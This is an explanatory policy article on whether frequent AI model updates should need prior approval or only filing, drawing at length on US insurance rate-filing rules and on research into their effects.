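# Prior approval versus file-and-use regimes for frequently updated AI models

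## What counts as an update to an AI model, and when can a regulator step in?

Prior approval and file-and-use are two ways of regulating changes to a product already on the market. Under prior approval, the maker may not use a change until a regulator approves it or a set period passes without objection. Under file-and-use, the maker files the change first and may then use it, immediately or after a short wait, unless the regulator objects. US states have long applied one or the other to insurance prices, and the agencies that oversee drugs and medical devices sort changes similarly. Lawmakers now face the same choice for AI models, which differ from insurance prices and drugs in that developers can change them on any working day and in several places.

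An update here means any change to a deployed AI system that can alter its behaviour, whether the developer changes the model itself or other parts of the system.

### The layers of a deployed system

A chatbot is a stack of components, and the model is only one of them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to that stack into three layers.

The model layer, at the bottom, consists of the weights, which are the numbers (often many billions) that are set in training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. A developer can change them by further training. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another (usually larger) one, also produces new weights, and quantisation stores the existing weights at lower numerical precision so that the model costs less to run. As an example of further training, the Chinese developer DeepSeek announced a new version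 of its V4-Flash model on 31 July 2026. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, this version kept the architecture and size of the preview version, and the company redid only the last stage of training. DeepSeek nevertheless reported that it scored far higher on benchmarks than the preview of V4-Pro, the other model in the family.

The system layer is everything the developer wraps around the weights:

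- The system prompt is a standing text that the developer places ahead of every conversation. OpenAI used it on 22 January 2026 to make the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, as OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record.
- Safety classifiers are separate models that screen what users send and what the main model answers, and can block either.
- Retrieval fetches documents for the model to draw on. Tools let it do things, such as search the web or run code.
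- Routing decides which of several models answers a request. In autumn 2025, for instance, OpenAI was sending ChatGPT conversations with signs of acute distress to models it thought better suited to them.
- The inference budget is the amount of computation the model may spend on an answer. ChatGPT users know it as "thinking time".

The top layer is the surface, which is either a chatbot or an API (application programming interface), the channel through which other companies' software calls the model. An update may reach one and not the other. DeepSeek's July update went only to the API, while the company's own app stayed on the older model. Users of the same chatbot may also get different behaviour. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for free users and subscribers to its Go plan, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*,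 an aggregator's copy of the company's announcements. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the old behaviour until they used up their message allowance and ChatGPT switched them to a fallback model that included the change.

A regulation has to specify which changes it covers. A rule about weights would cover DeepSeek's retraining but not OpenAI's new personality, although the second is the sort of change an ordinary user notices. Abraham and Bucknall argue that current governance frameworks have roughly this gap, since they focus on the model layer while many changes happen above it. A rule about every layer would cover too much, because even a corrected typo in the system prompt or a refreshed search index would count as an update. Any workable regime therefore needs a materiality threshold, above which a change triggers a heavier duty, and most of the difficulty lies in setting it.

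### Product names and snapshots

A regulator that approves a model also has to know which version it is approving. "GPT-5" is a product name, and the model it refers to may change. The identifier gpt-5-2025-08-07 refers to a snapshot, which is one fixed version. A software company that builds on the snapshot should get the same model until OpenAI retires it, while a company that requests a model by a general name gets whatever version the developer currently serves under that name.

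There are three kinds of update to distinguish. A new model has a new name and normally comes with a launch, often with a published safety evaluation. A new snapshot is a further version within an existing family, and the developer may move the general name onto it the same day, so some customers change model without doing anything. A silent update, as Abraham and Bucknall define it, is a change that materially affects what users experience without corresponding public disclosure. Their scoring is stricter and counts a change as disclosed only if the developer ties it to a named version and an effective date. An update is therefore still silent if the developer says that a chatbot's tone has improved but does not name a version.

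They applied these definitions to nine companies that offer their own models through an API. All nine provide dated or otherwise versioned identifiers, but only two publish a central list of which snapshot each general name currently points to. Seven of the companies also run a consumer chatbot, and none of them discloses which snapshot it uses. Eight of the nine keep a public change log, but the logs cover launches and prices much better than behaviour. Only three or four of the nine (the paper gives both figures) document changes in the behaviour of particular versions.

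A snapshot fixes only the model, so the provider can still change the system prompt and the classifiers around it. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets an outsider check that the system running today is the one described in the safety report. Such a check is probably technically feasible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each deployment with a content hash, a string computed from the files, so anyone who noted the hash during a test can later confirm that the same files are running.

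### How often updates come

The identifier deepseek-chat, which outside software used to reach DeepSeek's general chat model, is the best-documented case of a name staying the same while the model behind it changed. It covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. The dates below come from the company's log.

| Date | Version behind deepseek-chat | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
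| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | – |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | 42 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | 69 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | 96 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | 16 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | 88 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | 150 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | 32 |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | 7 |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | 63 |

DeepSeek announced each of these updates, but a regulator could not have relied on the version labels to identify the large changes. V3-0324 looks like a minor, date-stamped revision of V3, yet the company reported that its score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 39.6 to 59.4. V3.1-Terminus, by contrast, mostly fixed faults that users had reported, such as stray mixing of Chinese and English.

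DeepSeek continued to change the model behind a fixed name after it retired the name deepseek-chat. In April 2026 it pointed deepseek-chat at V4-Flash and announced that it would discontinue the name in July. It introduced a newer identifier, deepseek-flash, on 10 September, and on 17 October it replaced the model behind that identifier without changing the name or the way to call it.

Google follows the other pattern, releasing models under new names in quick succession. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) counts four Google releases in seven weeks in autumn 2026. That period runs from 30 September, when *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) covered Argon's launch to selected users, to Neon's release on 18 November. Neon then replaced Argon in the Gemini app, according to *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin,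 2026), so Argon cannot have been there much longer than seven weeks.

Changes to models already in use are less visible than launches. OpenAI's notes are about as good a public record of them as any large provider offers, and they list five from January to August 2026: a new personality on 22 January, a change to thinking time on 4 February, and adjustments to the style or tone of the Instant models on 10 February, 16 March and 28 May. With the October change to GPT-6, there were at least six by late November, or about one every eight weeks.

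The true rate is almost certainly higher. The February entry covers three changes on three dates, one of which corrected an accident. On 10 January, OpenAI had unintentionally reduced one thinking-time setting while shortening two others, and it restored that setting 25 days later. OpenAI also says it periodically adjusts default thinking times based on ongoing experiments. The public record does not establish that any provider updates weekly, but weekly updates are a reasonable planning assumption if changes to prompts, classifiers and settings count. No filing rule would have captured the accidental cut when it happened, because a developer cannot file a change it does not know it has made.

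### The possible duties, from approval to liability

The terms for the possible duties come mainly from insurance. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate, maintains a chart of each state's rules, *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers’ Compensation, Title* (2025). The chart ends with definitions that apply to AI with little adjustment and can be ranked from the heaviest duty to the lightest.

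Many prior approval regimes include a deemer period, a number of days after which a filing counts as approved if the regulator has not acted. Under file-and-use, the company must file a change before making it but does not need approval, and the regulator can still disapprove it later. Under use-and-file, the company may make the change first but must file it within a set number of days. The chart's "no file" category is lighter still, since the company sends nothing but must keep records and produce them when the regulator asks.

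The last option, which the chart does not show, is liability alone. The developer does not have to file anything with the regulator or keep records for it, but must pay if a court holds it responsible for harm the update caused. States can also combine these duties according to the size of the change, for example by requiring approval only for price rises above a certain percentage.

### One weekly update under three rules

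Suppose a company runs a general-purpose chatbot and releases a package of changes every Monday. This week's package loosens a safety classifier that has been blocking harmless questions about medicines. The looser classifier also lets through some questions about overdoses that it should block, and nobody has noticed.

Under prior approval with a thirty-day deemer period, a common length in the NAIC chart, the company must file the package and make its case before release. During that month, users continue to have harmless questions refused, but they aren't exposed to the fault. If the regulator finds the fault in time, it rejects the filing and no user encounters it. If the regulator does nothing, perhaps because it is overworked, the package counts as approved and goes live on day 30 with the fault. Without a deemer, the package and any other unreviewed filing would stay off the market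 indefinitely.

Because the company updates its model weekly, by day 30 it has prepared four more packages, each of which assumes the one before. If the rule lets filings overlap, users still get weekly updates, each a month late, but a rejection of the first package puts the next four in doubt. If each filing must wait until the previous one clears, the company can release only about twelve updates a year instead of fifty-two. It would presumably bundle its changes into larger packages, which are harder to review.

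Under plain file-and-use, the company files on Monday morning and releases the package that afternoon. Users get the better answers about medicines and the fault together. The burden of acting is now on the regulator, which must read the filing, find something wrong and order the company to stop. If it stays silent, the package remains in use. If it objects on day 20, the company has already released two later packages, so a rollback (restoring the earlier version) means fitting an old classifier into a system that has since changed. Many states soften file-and-use by adding a waiting period. With a thirty-day wait, the first month works just as it does under prior approval with a thirty-day deemer: the company files, the regulator stays silent and the change takes effect. The name of the regime is therefore less informative than how long the company must wait and what the regulator's silence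 means.

Use-and-file lets the company release a change first and file up to, say, thirty days later. The regulator cannot object to a change it does not know about, and by the time the filing is due, the company has released four newer packages. Until then, only users and the company can catch a fault. Companies sometimes do, as in June 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. With thirty days to file, OpenAI would have deployed and withdrawn the snapshot before the filing was due.

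A regulator that objects late to an insurance price can still correct most of the harm. In Florida, an insurer that raises a motor premium under use-and-file and turns out to have charged too much must refund the excess. The company in the example can restore its old classifier in an afternoon, but it has no comparable way to take back the answers about overdoses that it gave in the meantime.

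## How do insurance regulators decide which rate changes must wait?

An insurance rate is the price of a unit of cover, and the premium is what a customer pays after the insurer adjusts that rate for age, address and other factors. State laws test rates for three faults, all defined in Florida's car insurance statute, *Making and use of rates for motor vehicle insurance* (Florida Senate, 2024). A rate is excessive if it is likely to produce an unreasonably high profit for the risk, or if the insurer's expenses are unreasonably high for the service. It is inadequate if it is clearly too low, even with investment income, to cover projected losses and expenses. It is unfairly discriminatory if it clearly fails to reflect differences in expected losses and expenses between customers.

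The ban on inadequate rates protects consumers because an insurer that charges too little may be unable to pay claims. A reviewer therefore has to check whether a rate is too high or too low and how it affects different groups. The review takes data and time, and the filing rules determine whether customers pay the old rate or the new one until it ends.

### The filing rules in practice

Prior approval is strictest when there is no deemer period, and the NAIC chart shows none for personal car insurance in New Jersey. The state offers quicker decisions on smaller changes, taking 30 days if the new rate is within 3% of the old one and 45 days if it is within 7%.

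Where a deemer period exists, its length varies widely, from 15 days in Alaska to 90 in West Virginia for medical malpractice rates. The wait can also be longer than the stated period. New York gives its regulator 30 days on car insurance, but Public.Law's *Rates or rating plans* shows that the regulator may add another 30 days with cause and then a further 15, for a total of 75. If the filing lacks supporting information that the regulator needs, the period starts only when the insurer supplies it. Such a period protects an insurer if the regulator ignores its filing, but much less if the regulator keeps requesting information.

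File-and-use rules also vary widely. Ohio's car insurers can use a new rate as soon as they have filed it, while Michigan's must wait 90 days unless the director shortens the period. Georgia applies a 45-day wait to most lines whatever the size of the increase, but the commissioner may examine a rise of 10% to 25% and must examine anything larger.

Under use-and-file, Illinois car insurers must file a rate within 10 days of first using it, and most Utah insurers must file within 30. Utah's commissioner then has 90 days to disapprove the rate, so customers may have been paying it for four months by the commissioner's deadline.

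Flex rating combines two of these rules. Under the NAIC's definition, a rate needs prior approval only if it differs from the previously filed rate by more than a set percentage. Rhode Island sets this limit at 5% for casualty insurance, and Oregon sets it at 15% for commercial casualty. Alaska applies file-and-use with a 30-day wait, rather than prior approval, to changes that exceed its limit.

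Many states require no filing for large commercial buyers, presumably because a company with a broker and several bidders can look after itself. Texas defines these buyers by property value, revenue and premium, while Louisiana asks for an informational filing once a business pays $10,000 a year in premiums. These rules depend on who the customer is, regardless of the size of the rate change.

Whether a rate change must wait can also depend on the insurer. Kentucky's commissioner can order an insurer in poor financial condition to file its rates 30 days before using them, while its competitors file afterwards. The order lapses within a year.

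### An 8% rise in four states

Suppose a car insurer wants to raise its average rate across a state by 8% and change nothing else.

In California, an insurer has to apply for a rate rise and prove that it is justified. Under the statute (FindLaw's copy), the application is treated as approved 60 days after public notice unless the commissioner decides to hold a hearing or a consumer requests one within 45 days. If someone requests a hearing in time, the commissioner must hold it for a rise above 7% in personal lines (insurance for individuals and households), but can refuse it for a smaller rise by giving written reasons. A request could therefore delay an 8% rise in a case where a 7% rise might avoid the delay. The outer limit is 180 days from receipt, but a hearing that starts within that time can extend it until 60 days after the record closes.

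If a rate application is still undecided after two 30-day extensions, the California Department of Insurance calculates its own estimate of a lawful rate, according to its *Review of Rate Applications* (2024). If no outside party has petitioned for a hearing, or if the request is for 7% or less, the insurer has ten days to accept or reject that figure.

The insurer's rate change falls outside Connecticut's 6% flex band, so the ordinary rule for personal insurance applies. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, an insurer in a competitive market need only file by the day the rate takes effect or the day it sends out bills at the new rate, whichever is earlier. The commissioner can disapprove the rate as inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, but not as excessive. In a noncompetitive market, the insurer must wait 30 days, which the commissioner can extend by another 30, and the commissioner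 can also disapprove the rate as excessive.

In Florida, an insurer can file a new rate at least 60 days before using it and wait until the review and any litigation are over, or it can charge the new rate at once and file within 30 days. Florida calls the first option "file and use", although it is effectively prior approval with a 60-day deemer period.

According to LegalFix's *Filing rates and rate information* (2019), in Kentucky the insurer can normally charge the 8% immediately and file within 15 days. It needs approval first if the change moves the rates of any class of customers in any territory by more than 25% within twelve months. This can happen even when the average increase is 8%. If 90% of the insurer's premium income comes from customers whose rates rise 5%, and 10% from a class whose rates rise 35%, the average is 8% but the whole filing must wait for approval.

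| State | When the insurer may charge 8% more | What would delay it |
|---|---|---|
| California | On approval, or 60 days after public notice if nobody intervenes | A hearing, which is mandatory on a timely request because the rise exceeds 7% |
| Connecticut | On the day it files | A finding that the market is noncompetitive: 30 to 60 days |
| Florida | At once, or after a 60-day review | The insurer's own choice of the review |
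| Kentucky | At once | A move above 25% for any class in any territory, or a noncompetitive market: 30 to 60 days, longer with a hearing |

The same change may therefore wait several months in one state and not at all in another. Whether customers do better under the slower rule is an empirical question (see "Has prior approval of insurance rates worked better than filing?").

### Refunds, sharp rises and weak competition

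Under Florida's use-and-file rule, an insurer must refund or credit whatever the state's insurance office finds it charged above the actuarially justified rate. If a customer's annual premium rose from $1,000 to $1,080 and the office decides that the evidence supported only a 5% increase, the customer gets back $30 of the year's premium.

If an insurer waits until the office approves a rate or the 60 days run out, the office may not disapprove the rate as excessive for a year after it takes effect, unless the filing contained a material misrepresentation or error. An insurer that is sure of its figures can therefore act at once, while one that fears a refund order can wait 60 days and get a year of certainty. This seems to me the cleverest feature of the four systems, because it uses the insurer's private knowledge of how solid its filing is.

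Refunds work less well for the other two faults. When a rate proves inadequate, the replacement rate applies only to new and renewed policies, so the insurer cannot bill past customers for the shortfall. Florida also requires an insurer to file first and wait if it wants to treat a single zip code as its own pricing territory, however small the effect on its average rate. The insurer must have enough loss data from that area to justify the change.

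Kentucky's 25% trigger guards against sharp premium increases for a few people, but how well it does so depends on what the percentage measures. The NAIC chart describes it as a change of more than 25% in the premium of any particular policy, whereas the statute and the Kentucky Department of Insurance's *Review Requirements Checklist* (2019) refer to "any classification of risks". A test applied to each class could miss an increase that a test applied to each policy would catch. For example, a driver whom the insurer moves from a cheap class to an expensive one could pay 40% more even though neither class's rate has changed by more than 8%.

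The trigger for prior approval covers rate decreases as well as increases, which makes sense given the ban on inadequate rates. A prior approval filing also costs more than a use-and-file one, with the motor home checklist listing fees of $100 and $5 respectively. The insurer must report which policies the change affects most and how the effects are distributed, so the department sees more than the average effect.

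Several states apply stricter filing rules when a market is not competitive. Arkansas moves personal insurance from file-and-use with a 20-day wait to prior approval with a 60-day deemer period. Vermont moves from use-and-file to prior approval, while Oklahoma moves only from use-and-file to file-and-use with a 30-day wait. Wyoming makes the largest change, from no filing to prior approval, though its law presumes that a market is competitive until someone shows otherwise.

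In a competitive market, Connecticut drops its test for excessive rates, because an overpriced insurer loses business if customers can go elsewhere. The other two tests still apply because competition does not protect customers from an insurer that charges too little to pay its claims, and it may do little for a group that every insurer overcharges. By contrast, California's Proposition 103, which voters enacted in 1988, forbids the commissioner to consider the degree of competition at all.

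A switch of this kind needs a definition of the market and a rule for rates already in use. The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to insurance* defines the market by product (policies that buyers could readily substitute for one another) and by geography (the area in which buyers have reasonable access to sellers). In Kentucky, rates already in use stay in force after a finding that competition is absent, until the commissioner disapproves them.

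Legislatures have also set dates for switching between regimes. Florida barred insurers from using use-and-file to raise property insurance rates from January 2007 to May 2012, according to the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025). In New York, most lines outside the prior approval list are due to return to prior approval in July 2029.

### How wide should a flex band be?

The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of state lawmakers, publishes a model law on flex rating for states to copy. The *Property/Casualty Flex-Rating Regulatory Improvement Model Act* (2004) lets an insurer raise or lower its average statewide rate by up to 12% on the day it files. NCOIL intended the act as a transitional step for states moving from stricter rules to relying on open competition, and re-adopted the text on 18 July 2026.

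Connecticut's law uses almost the same wording but halves the band. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Personal and Commercial Risk Insurance Rating Practices* (2026) sets it at 6% statewide, and since 2013 has also capped the rise in any one territory at 15%. Within those limits the commissioner can still strike down a rate as inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, but not as excessive. An order issued more than 30 days after the filing affects only future contracts. In a competitive market, as the 8% example showed, the ordinary rule is already about as lenient, so the band chiefly benefits insurers in markets where competition has failed. This is odd, because excessive rates are most likely to last in those markets.

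Both laws add up an insurer's filings over twelve months, so an insurer can't stay under the limit by splitting a large rise into small ones. In Connecticut, a 4% rise in January followed by a 3% rise in June comes to 7.1%, and the second filing would not qualify. California's 7% threshold lacks this protection because the statute measures each request against the rate then in force. Two successive rises of 6.9% come to 14.3%, yet neither requires the commissioner to hold a hearing, though both still need approval.

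A twelve-month limit slows cumulative rate changes but does not cap them. An insurer that used Connecticut's full band every year would have raised its rates by 79% after ten years, and one that used NCOIL's would have nearly doubled them in six. Rising claims might justify the whole increase, but none of the filings would have been tested for excessiveness, and neither law requires regulators to compare the current rate with the last one that was tested.

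Nevada started its own programme on 1 January 2026 for insurance on homes and other real property, but not on business risks. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 376* (2025) gives the commissioner 15 days to find that a filing does not qualify. A filing found not to qualify can go through the ordinary procedure, and any other filing counts as approved. The bill lets the commissioner set the percentages, though the overall limit must be at least 3%, and allows a revision each June.

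The initial limits, in the Nevada Division of Insurance's *Program of Flex-Rated Filing* (2025), were 3% overall and 3% for any individual customer. Under these limits, the average premium can rise by 3% only if every customer's premium rises by exactly 3%, so an insurer has almost no room to charge some groups more and others less. The Division's *Proposed Permanent Regulation of the Commissioner of Insurance* (2025), a draft from the same month, would raise the limits to 4% overall and 10% for an individual, counting changes cumulatively over twelve months.

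Nevada differs in limiting the change for individual customers. Connecticut and NCOIL state that their percentages do not apply to individual customers. A legislature that caps only the average is worried about the insurer's total revenue, but capping individual changes shows that it is also worried about households whose bills rise 30% in a year. Lawmakers who want a percentage band for AI would have to make the same choice without an agreed unit such as the dollar (see "What should a materiality threshold measure?").

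Connecticut's legislature created its band in 2006 for three years and has extended it seven times, most recently to July 2030. Expiry dates force lawmakers to reconsider a relaxed rule, although the seven extensions suggest that this review may have become a formality.

### When the filing is a statistical model

The rate changes discussed so far have been single numbers, but many insurers now set prices with predictive models, which estimate a customer's expected claims from dozens of characteristics. A common type starts from a base rate and multiplies it by a factor, or relativity, for each characteristic. If the base is $1,000 and the relativity for young drivers is 1.30, a young driver pays $1,300.

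The insurer refreshes the model by re-estimating the relativities on newer data. Suppose a fifth of its customers are young drivers, and the refresh raises their premium 23%, from $1,300 to $1,600, while everyone else's falls 7.5%, from $1,000 to $925. The average premium stays at $1,060, so the statewide change is zero.

This refresh fits inside Connecticut's 6% band and NCOIL's 12% band, and even stays below Kentucky's 25% trigger. Only Nevada's individual limit would stop it, if Nevada's programme covered cars. A percentage band on the average rate change barely detects the kind of change that a new model makes.

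Connecticut's regulator considers the kind of change. PropertyCasualty360's *Connecticut guidance on flex rate filings* (2025) reports that changes to an insurer's rating plan do not qualify as flex filings, unless the insurer is adopting a plan already approved for another insurer. Examples of such changes include changes to class definitions, territory definitions, rating rules and the variables in a rating model. The examples do not include new weights on existing variables, but the wording could cover them.

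The NAIC chart defines a similar category, called modified prior approval. A revision based only on claims experience goes through file-and-use, while one that changes relativities or the expense ratio needs approval. Under that rule, the uniform 8% rise could take effect on filing, but the refresh with no average effect would have to wait. None of the chart's state entries uses the label, but it describes the problem better than a percentage does, because a change in who pays what is harder to understand and refund than a uniform rise.

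In California, every rate change must wait for approval, however small. The California Department of Insurance's *Prior Approval Rate Application Filing Instructions* (2026) require an application for any new or changed rule, rate or form, so an updated model that changes prices needs approval. The department's *Application Change Log* shows that the application has a separate form for non-catastrophe models.

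The NAIC's white paper on predictive models treats the review of a refresh as a comparison between the old model and the new one. It advises reviewers to ask why the new model is better and to obtain a list of the variables the insurer has dropped, with reasons. It also suggests a double-lift chart, for which the insurer sorts its policies by how much the two models' predictions differ, divides them into groups, and checks which model came closer to the actual losses in each group. The chart shows how the new model performs for the customers most affected by the update, whose results an overall accuracy score would hide among those of the many customers whose price hardly moved.

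Insurers often buy their models or loss estimates from outside firms, so regulators need a rule for who files when a supplier makes a change. Kentucky has long had one for advisory organisations, which compile loss data and pricing rules for many insurers. An insurer can adopt a single filing by such an organisation, or it can give notice of "blanket reference adoption", which covers all the organisation's current and future filings. Under blanket adoption, updates reach the insurer's prices by default. The insurer can postpone an update for up to a year in total by writing to the department, but after that it must make a full filing to opt out. This is close to the choice between a fixed model snapshot and a general model name, except that the supplier's update is on file with the regulator. Commercial vendors of data and models often have no such filing duty, and the NAIC set up a task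 force in 2024 to work on how states should oversee them.

The same difficulty is greater with catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible storms or fires to estimate losses that are too rare to estimate from past claims. A few specialist firms supply these models to much of the industry. In Florida, a standing expert body called the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology tests each hurricane model against published standards before insurers rely on it in rate filings. California also has a procedure for examining a catastrophe model separately from any one insurer's application. One review can then serve many filings, and the reviewers can include meteorologists and engineers as well as actuaries.

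The Florida commission accepts a named version of a hurricane model. Under its standards, the firm must give the model a new version number if a revision changes any estimated loss cost for Florida homes, no matter how small the change is or how much code the firm rewrote. This rule works because the model can be made to give the same losses each time it runs on the same inputs, so the firm and the commission can both check whether a revision changed them.

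## Has prior approval of insurance rates worked better than filing?

US states have used different filing rules for decades, so researchers can compare the results. Prior approval seems to hold price rises down slightly. Strict regulation may also lead insurers to leave a state or raise prices in others, but how strict a state is doesn't depend only on whether it requires prior approval. Much of the research comes from organisations with a stake in the answer, so it matters who paid for each study.

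### How long reviews take

The consultancy Milliman (2025), which sells data on rate filings, calculated average review times from public records. Car insurance filings approved in the year to June 2025 took an average of 67 days countrywide, 234 in California and 9 in Wisconsin. The table lists some of these averages with each state's rules.

| State | Rule for car insurance | Average days to approval |
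|---|---|---|
| California | Prior approval | 234 |
| New York | Prior approval | 159 |
| Colorado | File-and-use | 138 |
| Alabama | Prior approval | 46 |
| Michigan | File-and-use, with a wait of up to 90 days | 46 |
| Ohio | File-and-use | 38 |
| Illinois | Use-and-file | 33 |

California and New York are slow, as one would expect, but in other states, whether the law requires prior approval is a poor guide to how long review takes. Colorado's regulator takes three times as long as Alabama's, even though Alabama requires prior approval and Colorado doesn't. Colorado's average also fell from 592 days in 2021 to 101 in the first half of 2025. Some of that drop may be chance, since Milliman warns that one complicated filing can shift the average in a state that receives few.

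Only some of these figures are waiting times. Milliman counts every filing the same way, whatever the state's rule, and treats a status such as "filed" or "acknowledged" as approval. An Illinois insurer may charge a new rate before it files, so the 33 days there are how long the department takes to finish the paperwork while customers already pay the new rate. In Alabama, the 46 days are a delay before the insurer can charge it. The state's rule therefore matters a good deal to customers, even though it does not predict how fast the regulator works.

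Statutory deadlines are also a poor guide to how long approval takes. New York's average is more than twice the state's 75-day limit, presumably because many filings arrive incomplete and the 75 days have not yet started. According to the Insurance Research Council's *IRC Study Shows Disparities in Rate Regulation for Personal Auto Insurance*, average approval times rose by about 40% between 2010 and 2023. The number of filings held steady at roughly 10,200 a year, so a larger volume cannot explain the slowdown. The council has ties to the insurance industry and blames slow reviews for insurers' losses.

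In *Cross-Subsidization in Homeowners Insurance*, a May 2026 slide presentation for state regulators, Mike Goldman of the consultancy Perr & Knight argued that the formal regulatory model matters less than how much discretion the regulator exercises.

### Do strict states raise prices in lenient ones?

Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva (2022), in *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance*, measured each state's strictness from home insurance filings made between 2009 and 2019 rather than relying on regime labels. They compared the rate insurers needed to meet their actuarial targets with the rate they received after review. If an insurer's actuaries calculate that it needs a 10% increase and it receives 6%, it falls four percentage points short. The researchers ranked states by how far insurers fell short and divided them into three groups. They classed California and North Carolina as strict, and Virginia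 and New Hampshire as lenient.

They then compared how the same insurer changed its rates in different states after a disaster. In strict states, insurers were less likely to file for an increase after local losses, and the increases they received were smaller. In lenient states, rates rose after local losses and after losses in strict states. A wildfire in California, a strict state, would therefore raise prices in Virginia, which is lenient, but not in North Carolina, which is strict. A storm in Virginia would raise prices only there.

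States differ in many ways besides regulation, so the economists also compared postal areas on either side of borders between strict and lenient states. Neighbouring areas face nearly the same weather, and the economists compared the same insurer's prices for a single standard contract. After a disaster that hit both sides, prices rose more on the lenient side. The same happened after distant disasters, but only at insurers with heavy exposure to them. This is the best evidence in the study, because a general change in the risk of storms or fires should have affected every insurer on both sides of the border.

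The economists argue that a Californian fire can lead an insurer to raise its prices in Virginia because a large loss depletes its capital, which is expensive to replace from outside investors. The insurer then values immediate income more highly and accepts losing some Virginian customers, whom it had previously kept by charging less. Raising prices brings in more income only if competition in Virginia is weak enough for most customers to stay.

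The *Journal of Finance* published the study in June 2026. According to *How Insurance Regulation Moves Climate Risk Across State Lines*, a summary of that version, a $1 billion loss in a strict state raises prices in lenient states by 5.2%. The same loss in a lenient state raises prices by 0.8% in lenient states and 0.3% in strict ones.

The 2022 draft also estimated that rates in the lenient and middle groups would have grown 10 percentage points less without the spillovers, and that rates in the strict states would have grown 13 points more if those states had regulated like the others. The abstract of the published version, *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance*, keeps the main finding. It also reports that the widening gap between rates and risks increases exits from highly regulated states, whereas the draft described exits as rare, especially among large insurers. Harvard Business School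 funded Sen's part of the research, and Tenekedjieva worked at the Federal Reserve Board.

State regulators reject the idea that one state's customers pay for another's disasters. *U.S. Homeowners Insurance Rate Regulation* (2026), a draft by the Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force, sets out their case. The draft was open for comment until August, according to CAS's *NAIC Seeks Public Comment on Homeowners Insurance Rate Regulation White Paper* (2026). The regulators' main objection is that a gap between calculated and approved rates can appear even when the regulator has approved everything the insurer requested. An actuary's figure is one estimate within a plausible range, and insurers often request less than it supports because they fear losing customers.

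This objection is fair, but it weakens the study less than the regulators suppose. Oh and colleagues used the gap to sort states into groups, and their evidence of spillovers comes from how prices moved afterwards. They also checked the sorting in other ways and found that insurers earned systematically lower profits in the states they classed as strict.

The regulators also cite a review by the NAIC's research centre of actual filings. Its staff compared five Iowa filings from before a 2017 hailstorm in Minnesota with six from after it, and made similar comparisons in Virginia around two hurricanes and the 2018 Californian wildfires. They found no out-of-state losses in the calculations, and no change of method that would have brought such losses in indirectly. But an insurer can charge more in Virginia without altering its calculations, by asking for more of the increase that those calculations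 already support. The reviewers also compared calculated and proposed rates, but with four to eight filings on each side of an event, they had little chance of detecting an effect of 5%.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a subsidy between states. The regulators count one only if rates are unjustifiably low in one state and unjustifiably high in the other. By that test, a Virginian can pay a higher premium because of a Californian fire without paying a subsidy, as long as the premium stays within the range that actuaries can justify.

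Kalda, Sharma and colleagues (*Beyond the Storm*, 2025) likewise found that premiums rise in areas a disaster has missed. They link the size of the rise to how sensitive customers are to price. Spillovers therefore look real, but it is less certain how much of them strict regulation causes.

### Prices, supply and volatility

The Consumer Federation of America's *Nationwide Study of Auto Insurance Regulation Finds that Consumers Fare Better* (2008) provides the clearest finding in favour of prior approval. Car insurance rates in the fifteen prior approval states rose 54% from 1989 to 2005, less than under any other system except state-set rates, which only one state used. California did best, with a rise of 12.9%. Insurers in the prior approval states made slightly lower profits, and competition was about as strong as elsewhere.

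The federation is an advocacy group that was campaigning against deregulation when it released the study, and its comparison cannot isolate the effect of the filing rule. California's Proposition 103 also repealed the insurers' antitrust exemption and limited the expenses they could pass on to customers. The federation itself lists strong seat-belt laws among the state's merits, and fewer injuries lower the cost of claims under any filing rule. California may not account for the whole result, though. If the 54% is a simple average, leaving California out raises it only to about 57%.

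Insurers object that strict price regulation drives companies away and leaves more customers in residual markets, the last-resort schemes for people ordinary insurers turn down. Yet their trade body, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, agrees with the consumer group on the direction of the effect. In a presentation to regulators, APCIA (2026) reported that rate increases are lower in prior approval states, but by just over 1%. If that means one percentage point off each year's increase, it would compound to about 17% over the sixteen years in the consumer group's study. But the increases that insurers calculated they needed were also lower in those states, so regulation may not explain all of the difference.

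*The Role of Collective Pricing in Auto Insurance* (Eisenach, 1985), a staff report for the Federal Trade Commission, found no significant difference in premiums or claims between prior approval states and the rest. When Eisenach accounted for how each state's commissioner was likely to behave, prior approval appeared to raise premiums in some states and lower them in others. Eisenach called the measures crude and the results only suggestive. Still, such opposite effects would cancel, which could be one reason why averages across all prior approval states come out small.

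Research on supply and volatility is also divided. *The Impact of Regulation on the Availability and Profitability of Auto Insurance* (Kelly, Kleffner and Li, 2013) covers six Canadian provinces with private car insurance. Prior approval had no significant effect on the volatility of loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) or on the number of drivers in last-resort schemes. Canada's public research council for the social sciences funded the work, and an insurers' association supplied data.

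Several US studies that Kelly and colleagues review did find larger last-resort markets and more volatile loss ratios under prior approval. The Canadian result suggests a reason for the difference. Provinces often introduced prior approval alongside other measures, and the researchers estimated their effects separately. Orders to cut rates and a cap on premiums did enlarge the last-resort schemes. Insurers may therefore turn customers away because the government holds the price too low, rather than because they must wait for permission to change it. However, the sample included only six provinces, so the analysis could have missed a real effect of prior approval.

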